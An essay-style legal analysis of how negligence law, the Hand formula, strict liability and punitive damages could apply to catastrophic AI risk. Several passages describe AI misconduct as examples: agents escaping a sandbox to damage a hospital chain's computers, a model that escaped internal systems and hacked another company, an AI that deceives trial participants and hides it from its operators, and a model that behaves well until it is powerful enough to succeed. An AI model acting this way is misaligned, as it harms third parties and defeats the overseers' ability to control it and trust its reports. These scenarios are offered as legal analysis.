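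In a suit against an AI developer, the plaintiff could ask who wrote the safety report and whether they also had to meet a launch date. The developer's messages might show that it rewrote its safety argument when a test went badly, or that employees who raised doubts were penalized. A jury can understand this evidence much more easily than the inner workings of a model.

Evidence of bias within the developer's organization shows only that its estimate is unreliable. In Ord and colleagues' terms, it bears on P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed, but gives almost no information about P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A careless laboratory may still be running a harmless experiment. The method could also be used to condemn almost any large project, because all organizations have loyal staff, deadlines and leaders who want a particular answer.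 A judge would therefore need some idea of how much worse than normal the developer was. The plaintiff's experts may also be biased, and a company that knew what judges were looking for could set up an impressive review board and ignore it.

Johnson also designed the method mainly for a request to stop the collider before it started, where the judge might only have to decide whether there were serious questions. A negligence plaintiff, by contrast, has to show that the developer should have taken a particular precaution. Evidence about the institution helps most when that precaution was a change to the institution, such as an outside review, because evidence that makes the developer's safety argument look unreliable also makes the review look more valuable.

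### Deciding without an exact figure

*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* argues that people who manage risks often have to use rough probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials. Risk managers cannot avoid a decision by waiting for better numbers, whereas a court can hold that the plaintiff has not proved the case. Even so, a court does not always need an exact figure to decide.

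A court can start with the break-even probability, which is 1 in 100 million for a $1 billion precaution at the working figure for L, and compare it with the credible estimates of ΔP. If the admissible estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the experts disagree by a factor of 100, but the precaution is justified under the Hand test on every estimate. The disagreement affects the outcome only if some credible estimates fall below the break-even probability.

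Comparing precautions also removes some of the uncertainty. Suppose an outside review costs $20 million and would remove 10% of a model's risk, while a delay costs $200 million and would remove 20%. The review removes five times as much risk per dollar, whatever the total risk is. It is worthwhile if the total risk exceeds 1 in 500 million, while the delay is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1 in 100 million. A plaintiff would therefore do better to plead the failure to commission the review. The developer's past spending is also a useful benchmark. If it had already paid $200 million for another safeguard that removed 10% of the same risk, it could hardly argue that $20 million was too much to remove a further 10%.

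The burden of proof matters when some estimates of the risk reduction are above the break-even figure and others are below it. A plaintiff has to prove negligence on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that a $1 billion precaution would have lowered the risk by 1 in a million, and a 60% chance that it would have done nothing. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in 2.5 million, which is 40 times the break-even figure, so the developer fails the Hand test. But if the plaintiff has to prove that the precaution would have lowered the risk at all, the developer wins, because the jurors think it probably wouldn't have.

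The first approach fits negligence law better, because breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done with the evidence available at the time. Such a developer would not have ignored a 40% chance that the danger was real. In this example, even a 1% chance would have justified the cost. The plaintiff must therefore prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the evidence before the release supported at least a 1% chance that the danger was real. Test results, internal warnings or a convincing account of how the catastrophe could happen might be enough.

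## Counting the burden of holding a model back

For an AI release, the burden of precaution (B) can be anything from a few million dollars to a noticeable share of world economic growth, depending on which untaken precaution the plaintiff names and whose losses the court counts. Hand thought B was the only term that courts could ever estimate in numbers, and a company does know far more about its own costs than anyone knows about the odds of a catastrophe.

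### From more testing to no training

Suppose a new model cost $5 billion to train and would earn its developer $1.5 billion a month more than the model it replaces, for the 20 months until a better one comes out. These figures are invented, because AI companies rarely publish the profit from a single model. For scale, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) cites a report that America's largest technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on AI this year.

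The table lists six precautions a plaintiff might plead, each with its cost to the developer and its break-even probability, using the working figure of $100 quadrillion for L.

| Untaken precaution | Cost to the developer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| More testing before the same launch date | $10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| Stronger safeguards | $200 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Two months of access for trusted users only, at half the profit | $1.5 billion | 1 in 67 million |
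| A six-month delay | $9 billion | 1 in 11 million |
| No release | $30 billion | 1 in 3.3 million |
| No training | $25 billion | 1 in 4 million |

Not training the model would have cost the developer less than not releasing it, because the developer would have saved the $5 billion. By the launch date, the developer has spent that money whether or not it releases the model, so the money is not part of the burden of holding the model back. A plaintiff might therefore prefer to plead that the developer should never have trained the model. But there was no model to test before training, so the evidence that it would be dangerous is much weaker.

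Most of these precautions also have effects that the table leaves out. More testing adds little burden only if it fits into the schedule. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google launched a rival. If that is true, the burden of proper testing would have been mainly the loss of that lead, with the testers' wages a very small part.

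Safeguards can burden users more than they burden the developer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity. That may stop some attackers, but honest security researchers who ask similar questions could get worse answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited access to some powerful models at first. If the first users run power grids or computer networks, they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools, which also lowers the risk of the later public release. Delaying release to everyone lowers that later risk only if someone uses the time to prepare for it.

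Withholding a model from release still leaves some risk. The developer may use the model for its own research, and someone may steal it. Ramakrishnan mentions a model that escaped from a developer's internal systems and hacked another company. The reduction in risk (ΔP) from withholding a model is therefore smaller than the model's total risk.

To find the efficient level of care, a court would compare each precaution with the next cheaper one. In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry (2023) imagines an activity with an expected harm of $200. Spending $20 would cut this to $50, and spending $100 would eliminate it. The $20 precaution is efficient because spending another $80 would prevent only $50 more in expected harm. The $100 precaution looks worthwhile only if it is compared with the full $200.

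The Restatement's reporters say that courts do not usually reason this way. Instead, courts let the plaintiff name a precaution, then compare it with what the defendant did. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the developer should have waited six months, even if the first month would have provided nearly all the benefit. The developer could answer that one month was enough, but if it hadn't waited even that long, it would be conceding that it was negligent.

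### Whether "do not release" is a precaution

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Ramakrishnan describes a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians in danger, but few judges would let a jury call that negligent.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), compares AI cases to car accidents. After an SUV hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil thinks courts probably won't examine the decision to train and deploy a poorly understood model either.

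Courts have practical reasons for this restraint. The value of a trip is subjective, and a judge has no good way to measure it. Posner thought courts could not compare whole industries either, even though most of what is at stake there can be measured in money. He wrote that the Hand formula, taken literally, would require a court to ask whether canals could safely replace a dangerous railroad, but he did not expect courts to try.

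Weil argues in his critique of the formula that reasonable risks therefore fall on outsiders. Suppose a developer could earn $2 billion by launching one more AI service. Even with every worthwhile safeguard, the service would cause $3 billion in expected harm to people who never use it. A court that considers only safeguards would find no negligence, so the developer would launch the service and society would be $1 billion worse off.

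Weil adds that courts neglect the choice between types of activity. An SUV is more likely than a small sedan to kill a pedestrian it hits, and a rottweiler's bite is worse than a poodle's, yet courts rarely weigh the owner's reasons for choosing the more dangerous option. The nearest equivalent in AI is the choice between running a model on the developer's own computers and publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. But publishing the weights also lets independent researchers study the model and makes it harder for a few companies to dominate the market.

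A negligence rule can lead to too little activity as well as too much. Weil borrows an example from Gilo and Guttel about a factory that makes $1,000 at low output while doing $110 of harm, or $1,100 at high output while doing $130 of harm. A taller smokestack would cost $120 and prevent all the harm. At low output the smokestack costs more than the harm it would prevent, so the factory can pollute without liability and keep $1,000. At high output the smokestack costs less than the harm, so the factory must build it to avoid liability and keeps only $980. The factory therefore stays at low output, although society would gain $980 from high output with the smokestack and only $890 from low output without it. An AI developer might similarly keep a service just small enough that a court would not expect an expensive safeguard.

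Weil takes the argument further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. Some failures will come from behavior that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, he argues, a court cannot name a reasonable precaution, so it has no basis for finding negligence.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. Calling this too much activity or too little care is a matter of wording, and standard jury instructions refer only to reasonable care. Perry likewise mentions that "refrain from the activity" could be treated as an extreme precaution whose burden is the benefit forgone. The Louisiana Supreme Court described the burden this way in *Levi v. Southwest Louisiana Electric Membership Cooperative* (1989). According to a comment in the Restatement, a party might claim that the decision to engage in an activity was itself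 negligent.

The closest precedents are drug cases. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by saying it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. A company that admitted releasing something it could not control would risk punitive damages.

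Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger. The release of a model is a single, documented business decision, and a court can examine it much more easily than a driver's choice of route. But the standard in *Lance* is hard to meet, because a model that helps millions of people is not too harmful for anyone to use. The Restatement also allows a judge to find no duty when the plaintiff objects to the defendant making a product at all. A plaintiff would be safer pleading that the developer should have waited for the results of a particular test than that it should never have released the model.

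### Whose lost benefits count

In *Conway v. O'Brien*, Hand compared the danger to others with the interest that the defendant "must sacrifice to avoid the risk". Perry finds that courts have followed this wording ever since. With rare exceptions, they count a precaution's burden on the defendant and ignore its burden on everyone else.

Perry thinks this is a mistake and gives the example of a bus driver taking medical staff from a train station to a hospital at fifty miles an hour. Slowing to thirty would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, so under the usual test the driver is negligent not to slow down. But the staff would arrive late, and their patients would lose care worth $480. The full cost of slowing down is therefore $530, more than the $500 it saves. A driver who fears liability will slow down anyway and leave society worse off.

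A few courts have reasoned as Perry recommends. In *Boykin v. Louisiana Transit Co.* (1998), a car hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the light gave walkers little time. The Louisiana Supreme Court weighed the danger to the pedestrian against the additional highway collisions that a longer red light would have caused by stopping more traffic. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a fallen power cable touched a telephone line, and the noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the power company should have hung wire baskets where the lines crossed. The New Hampshire Supreme Court found for the company because the baskets might have held live cables over the street, where they could have killed people.

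If a court accepts Perry's argument, the burden of holding a model back includes what users would lose. Someone who pays $20 a month for a model but would pay up to $100 loses $80 of value for each month of delay. A court that counts losses to people other than the developer also has to count their gains. Some of the developer's lost customers would go to a competitor, whose extra profit would offset part of the developer's $9 billion loss from a six-month delay.

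Perry would count only effects that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. A late bus might make one passenger miss a play and another miss a dying relative's last words, but an ordinary driver has no way of knowing this. A court that tried to include such losses would mostly be speculating.

Perry argues from efficiency, and he accepts that a conventional account of fairness between injurer and victim leaves out third parties. Someone who agrees with Wright that it is wrong to endanger strangers for profit is unlikely to be reassured that other strangers also benefit. This objection is weaker when the same people face the danger and receive the benefit. In *Benson v. Penn Central Transportation Co.* (1975), a passenger complained that a cab had no seat belts, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said a jury could consider whether installing them would raise fares or reduce service.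 The passengers at risk would also have been the ones facing higher fares or reduced service.

Extinction threatens everyone, including patients waiting for new drugs, but people do not share the benefits and dangers equally. A seriously ill eighty-year-old has much to gain from faster medical research and relatively few years to lose, while a healthy child is in the opposite position.

### Delayed medicines and lost growth

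Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year and AI will eventually cure it. Each month of delay in the cure means 50,000 more deaths. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that holding back a particular model for a month would delay the cure by a month, the expected loss is 50 lives. At $13 million a life, that adds $650 million to B.

The dollar value of a life cancels out, however, because there are lives on both sides. Fifty lives out of 8.2 billion is 1 in 164 million, so on lives alone, a month's delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that. This threshold is the same whether a life is valued at $13 million or $50,000, but the dollar value matters again once the developer's lost profit is included.

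The possible medical benefits go far beyond one disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. That condition is ordinary mortality, since everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine. In his simplest model, if people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would extend that to about 1,400 by keeping them as healthy as a typical 20-year-old, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

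The 97% figure comes from a simple model that treats the thousandth year of life as being worth as much as the next one, and Bostrom does not conclude that a risk that high is acceptable. His later models relax this assumption and allow for progress in safety research, but accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in them. In many cases, the best plan under these models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

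Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. When a court likewise leaves future generations out of L, the harm from delay looks large, because the people who die while waiting are a significant fraction of everyone counted. If the court included the billions of people who might live later, a few years' delay would matter much less compared with extinction.

One company's decision about one model is also much smaller than the choice Bostrom describes. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If holding a model back for a month delayed the end of aging by a month, 5 million more people would die, and the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 1,640 to be worthwhile. If it delayed the end of aging by only an hour, about 6,800 more people would die, and the risk would have to fall by at least 1 in 1.2 million. Nobody knows which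 delay is closer to the truth, or whether AI will end aging at all.

Jones points out that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He notes that many experts think the catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least that large. By his figures, a 1% risk of death from AI over the next two decades could justify spending 5% of output a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works.

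An earlier paper by Jones, which *The AI Dilemma* summarizes for non-economists, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest version, using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

g > δ × v,

where g is the growth rate with AI, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Suppose g is 10%, δ is 1% and v starts at 6. The risk then costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption a year, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so people should go ahead. But as they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. When v reaches 10, they should stop.

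How long people should use AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should use AI for 40 years, becoming about 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. Economists would struggle to settle which assumption is right, and a jury could not settle it.

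The summary also extends the model to economies that grow without AI, which weakens the case for taking large risks. If output would have grown by 2% a year anyway, AI adds only eight percentage points. Similarly, the benefit of releasing a single model is only its improvement over the models people already have. World output is about $9 trillion a month. If holding back one model lowered that by 0.1%, a month's delay would cost about $9 billion, and the break-even probability would be 1 in 11 million.

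A developer that wants credit for future cures and growth can't easily tell a jury that forecasts of catastrophe are too speculative to consider, then ask the same jury to rely on a forecast that its model will cure cancer. Perry's foreseeability limit would exclude many claims about such benefits. The developer could more easily prove smaller benefits. For example, it could call a drug company that already uses its older model to testify and show how much time the new one would save.

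### When a rival would release anyway

Developers often argue that holding a model back achieves nothing because a competitor will soon release one just as capable. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, and that Chinese open-weight models would do so within a year and a half.

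The argument concerns ΔP. Let r be the risk that a developer's release adds, q the chance that a rival fills the gap if the developer holds back, and s the risk that the rival adds by doing so. Then

ΔP = r − q × s.

Suppose r and s are both 1 in a million, and the rival has a 90% chance of filling the gap. Holding back then lowers the risk by only 1 in 10 million. At the working figure for L, the value of holding back falls from $100 billion to $10 billion, barely more than the $9 billion cost of a six-month delay.

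But a rival that creates the same danger also provides most of the same benefits. Patients get their drugs from research done with the rival's model, and the rival earns the profit that the developer gives up. If the court counts everyone's gains and losses, B shrinks along with ΔP, and the comparison may hardly change. The developer benefits most from the argument when the court counts only the developer's own costs, because B then stays at $9 billion while ΔP falls.

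How much risk a company removes by holding a model back also depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist needs only one model, so a second with the same abilities adds little to the risk of misuse. But each model could escape human control independently, so each one adds to that risk. If two companies each release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping and destroying humanity, the total risk is about two in a million. If one company holds back, it removes about half of that risk, even if the other goes ahead.

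The argument is even weaker when the untaken precaution is a safeguard. A developer that makes its own model less likely to escape has reduced the danger whatever its rivals do. The benefit of a filter against weapons requests does depend on rivals, since a refused user can try another company's model. If the nearest rival is a year behind, holding a model back also gives hospitals and power companies a year to improve their defenses.

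Holding a model back could make things worse if the rival is more careless, because s is then larger than r and ΔP can be negative. A developer that believes this will see its own release as a safety measure, and it has a commercial incentive to believe it. Releasing a model can also speed up rivals. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases something harmful. Meta would have contributed to the danger, but Weil doesn't think a court could plausibly hold it liable.

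If five companies can each excuse themselves by pointing to the other four, none is negligent, even though all five could have held back together. This excuse is stronger if a court takes the others' conduct as given, as Feldman and Kim think Hand did. If the court instead assumes that the others act efficiently, and it is efficient for all five to hold back, then each must hold back. The excuse also resembles a defense of industry custom, which courts do not treat as conclusive.

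The claim that another company's model would have caused the same harm later does little to help a developer whose model has already caused it. Courts ask what actually happened, and they have rules for cases with several wrongdoers. If two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, both people who started them are liable. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his.

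The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters, and decades later the daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A victim of an AI-assisted attack might ask for the same remedy if nobody could identify the model used. But AI models differ greatly in their safeguards, whereas the pills were chemically identical, so a careful developer could fairly object to paying for its competitors' carelessness.

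Identifying the model is easiest when the developer runs it on its own computers and keeps records of its use. Ramakrishnan observes that published weights leave no such records, so the more dangerous form of release can make a lawsuit harder to win. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would partly address this problem. A developer that published weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any version of the model. If several developers had contributed to the model, the victims could collect full damages from any one of them, which could then recover the others' shares. The bill does not extend this shared liability to rivals whose models played no part.

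### Negligence or strict liability

Weil would spare courts most of these calculations by making developers strictly liable. They would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as people who use explosives or keep tigers already must. A developer would still weigh its costs against the danger, but privately and with better information than a court has, so no judge or jury would need to measure B. Weil argues that strict liability would also give developers a reason to invent new safety methods, whereas negligence mainly requires them to use established ones. And because developers would pay even for harm that every reasonable precaution failed to prevent, they would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

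Ramakrishnan objects that developers bear these costs without receiving all the benefits. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion, bring users and the public a further $10 billion in benefits, and cause $5 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $7 billion on balance. Under strict liability the developer would lose $3 billion, so it would not release the model. A negligence court that counted the benefits to users and the public would find the release reasonable.

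Perry's bus example shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. Under strict liability, the driver can either slow down at a cost of $50 or pay for $500 of expected injuries. The driver slows down, and nobody has to pay for the $480 worth of care that the hospital's patients lose.

Weil answers that governments should subsidize activities that benefit outsiders instead of letting the people who carry them out injure others without paying for it. He also says that strict liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would help. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine to harm themselves, and earns almost nothing from the many people those answers help, it will make the model refuse such questions.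 A large grant for AI research doesn't change that decision. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design one that does.

This advantage of negligence depends on courts counting the benefits to the public, which Perry shows they seldom do. Ramakrishnan points out that judges can also protect useful activities by ruling that there is no duty of care when liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. But such a ruling protects careless developers as well as careful ones.

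Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives developers better incentives when a catastrophe would bankrupt them. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programs, and a catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage. The last column adds the cost of each program to the developer's expected liability, which can never exceed its assets.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total cost if always liable |
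|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The Hand formula requires the comprehensive program, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic program because it has the lowest total cost. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives developers a significant incentive to do more, because a careful developer can escape liability altogether.

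The figures support this only in part. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, paying $50 million instead of $60 million. But if courts correctly required the comprehensive program, the developer would have to pay $200 million to escape liability, and would find it cheaper to adopt the basic program and risk bankruptcy. In this example, negligence improves on strict liability only when the court requires less care than the formula implies. A developer with $100 billion in assets would choose the comprehensive program under either rule, but no company has enough assets for this to work when the potential harm is extinction. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes.

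The two rules also differ in what a plaintiff has to prove. As Ramakrishnan reports, Weil argues that victims will struggle to show that more testing would have prevented their injuries, because nobody can trace what happens inside a model. Under strict liability, they would only have to show that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that courts in negligence cases often require less proof of causation when a defendant has clearly been careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

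A compromise would apply strict liability only to the worst outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. A court would not have to decide what the developer should have done in those cases, though the developer still could not pay more than its assets. The bill leaves negligence law in place for everything else.

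Without a statute, a court would have to classify the activity as abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects this to be difficult because courts seldom apply that label to merely selling a dangerous item, and the Restatement excludes activities in common use, which may soon include running highly capable models. Courts would also have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably qualifies, but the ability to find weaknesses in complicated software might not, especially if it helps defenders more than attackers. Deciding that would mean weighing the ability's risks against its benefits, so the court would again have to estimate B.

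Strict liability might also cost the people it protects more than the added safety is worth to them. In an abstract that Robinette posted online, Geistfeld points out that many people already have insurance that covers their injuries. If developers had to insure against the same injuries, the public would in effect pay for the coverage twice.

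## Bringing a risk of catastrophe before a court

A court can apply the Hand formula only if someone brings it a case, and a risk of extinction makes that difficult. Nobody would be left to sue after the catastrophe, and before it there is usually no negligence claim, because negligence requires an injury as well as carelessness. Johnson gives the example of someone who drives carelessly all day but hits nobody. However dangerous the driving was, it did not violate anyone's legal rights.

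That leaves two kinds of suit. Someone who has suffered a smaller harm from a model can sue over that harm and argue that the developer should have taken more care because of the larger danger. Or someone can ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop the dangerous conduct before it causes a catastrophe.

### Suing over a smaller harm

Suppose a developer is testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. The agents get out and do $50 million of damage to a hospital chain's computers. The chain says the developer should have built a stronger sandbox and monitored it constantly, which would have cost $200 million. If there was a 40% chance of such a break-in and these precautions would have prevented it, they would have avoided an expected loss of $20 million. That is a tenth of their cost,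 so the developer was not negligent.

The chain's lawyers then argue that escaped agents could have done far worse. If the stronger sandbox would also have lowered the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100 million, that reduction is worth $1 billion at the working figure for L, the size of the loss. The precaution's total expected benefit is then $1.02 billion, against a cost of $200 million. Even a reduction of 1 in 556 million would have justified the cost. The hospital chain can therefore win only if the jury counts the risk of extinction, although its damages are $50 million either way.

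If the stronger sandbox had cost $10 million, the chain could have won without mentioning extinction. Mentioning it would then have been unwise, because the developer could have used it to make the whole claim look far-fetched.

The obstacle for the hospital chain is the harm-within-the-risk rule in Section 29 of the Restatement, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, an extract from an online casebook, quotes *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court explained that such limits exclude consequences that are "mere fortuity".

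In the sandbox example, the two harms have much the same cause. Agents that escape, break into other computers and go unnoticed have taken what might be the first steps toward a loss-of-control catastrophe. The sandbox was there to prevent those steps, so the break-in was not a coincidence.

The chain should lose if it argues instead that the developer should have delayed its tests for six months, and the only good reason to wait was that the model might help someone design a deadly virus. Suppose an engineer would have happened to notice the hole in the sandbox during the delay. The chain can then prove factual cause, because the delay would have prevented the break-in. But the risk that made it careless not to wait was a pandemic, and the damage to the computers did not result from that risk, just as the bruised foot in the earlier example did not result from the risk that the loaded gun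 would fire.

If the missing precaution was a filter on questions about biology, a claim based on this chain of events would fail even sooner, because the filter would not have kept the agents in the sandbox.

Misuse by criminals can also fall within the rule. Another casebook page on H2O lists intervening causes among the complications of Section 29. If a criminal had used the model to attack the hospitals, the developer might blame the criminal. That defense would be weak if the chain alleged that the developer had left out a safeguard against criminals.

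Even in the sandbox example, the developer could argue that damaged computers and human extinction are different kinds of harm. The strength of that argument depends largely on what negligence means. *Negligence in the Air* distinguishes the view that negligence is always relative to a particular person and a particular type of harm from the view that conduct is simply negligent or not. Under the first view, the jury may ask only whether the developer was careless toward the hospital chain with respect to its computers, so extinction is irrelevant and the expected loss is $20 million. Under the second, the jury may judge the conduct as a whole, so every foreseeable harm counts.

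The wording of Section 29 does not settle the question. Two risks together made the developer's conduct unreasonable, but the risk of a break-in contributed only $20 million of the $1.02 billion. The conduct would have been negligent without that risk, but not without the risk of extinction. On a strict reading, only the risk of extinction made the conduct wrongful, so the hospital chain loses, even though the harm it suffered was far more likely than extinction.

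Under a looser reading, the break-in need only be among the harms that a careful developer would have had in mind. The Court of Appeals of Iowa (2022), applying Section 29, said that a judge who considers the issue before trial must start with the whole range of harms that the conduct risked. This favors the hospital chain, at least in getting its case to a jury. The looser reading also better fits the rule's purpose, which is to exclude coincidences.

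Porat would go further and abolish the rule. As Green and Gilead (2024) explain in their reply, *Maligned Misalignments*, he argues that Section 29 creates a mismatch between liability and the standard of care, because courts consider all foreseeable risks when they set that standard. Without the rule, the hospital chain could recover even in the virus example. But Iowa's Supreme Court has adopted Section 29, and a plaintiff in a state that follows it has to show that the smaller harm and the catastrophe are connected by more than chance.

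### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Even if the hospitals won the sandbox case, the developer would not have enough reason to be careful in future. If it has to pay $50 million whenever agents break out, and the chance of a breakout is 40%, its expected liability is $20 million. It would save money by skipping the $200 million precaution and paying the hospitals.

Weil proposes to close this gap with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he describes some harms as "practically non-compensable". They include extinction, disasters after which the courts no longer function, and losses too large for a company and its insurers to pay. His original article used a threshold of $1 trillion for such losses, but he thinks the largest insurance policies now cover around $10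 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let a developer raise it by showing it can buy more insurance.

Since nobody can collect damages after such a disaster, Weil would charge the developer when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The punitive damages for one plaintiff come from a formula in his *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

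S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that would be too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable injuries.

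EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion in damage on average. N is therefore $2 billion, and each participant receives a hundredth of it, or $20 million, in addition to the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

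Under the last part of the formula, plaintiffs receive more if their injuries are closely connected to the larger danger. Suppose deception injured only half of the participants, and the other half received the wrong dose because of a typing error. Preventing deception might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe (EP = 1), while preventing typing errors might reduce it only a little (EP = 0.2). The average EP is 0.6, so each deceived participant gets about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million, which keeps the total at $2 billion.

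N covers all the risk the developer created, not just the part that an untaken precaution would have removed. Weil's award therefore fits best with strict liability, which he also favors.

The jury would have to estimate N as a reasonable developer would have before deploying the system. Weil suggests that experts test whether the system could cause each kind of catastrophe, and estimate how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the results gives a minimum, because experts may have missed some dangers. The accident can help them choose what to test, but it should not raise their estimates, since the developer could not have known it would happen.

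Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes, but argues that this matters little as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the amount they expect to pay. That is a reasonable argument for car accidents, where errors average out over thousands of cases. But there may be only a handful of awards against AI developers, and any one of them could be enormous. At the working figure for L, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction makes N $100 billion. That is ten times what Weil thinks insurers will cover, so the award could be impossible to collect, like the judgment it is designed to replace.

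The law would also have to change. Courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil expects either to be hard to prove in most AI cases. Courts also hesitate, on constitutional grounds, to award punitive damages that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change the law themselves, but he prefers legislation, because developers would then know about the liability before deciding what to deploy.

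The most serious objection is that a catastrophe may come without any near misses. In the clinical trial, the developer pays $2 billion after a disaster. If the chance of such a disaster was only 10% before deployment, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The formula can correct for this if CT is the harm expected in advance, because a smaller CT raises every award, bringing the total to $20 billion. But if the chance of such a near miss was 1 in 1,000, the total would have to be $2 trillion, which no company could pay.

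Some dangerous systems might produce no near misses. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to succeed would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Developers might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits than to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly in these cases, though he sees no strong reason to think they are likely.

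Recent events give him some support. California reports that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, so near misses of one kind are common. But a near miss leads to damages only if it injures someone who can sue. The incidents a company detects are also weak evidence of how many models could avoid detection.

### Asking a judge to stop the danger

Johnson describes how people who feared the Large Hadron Collider sued in several countries before any accident had happened. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. The European Court of Human Rights refused to take interim measures, in a short email that gave no reasons. A plaintiff in Germany failed to make the government use its CERN membership to prevent the collider from operating at full power.

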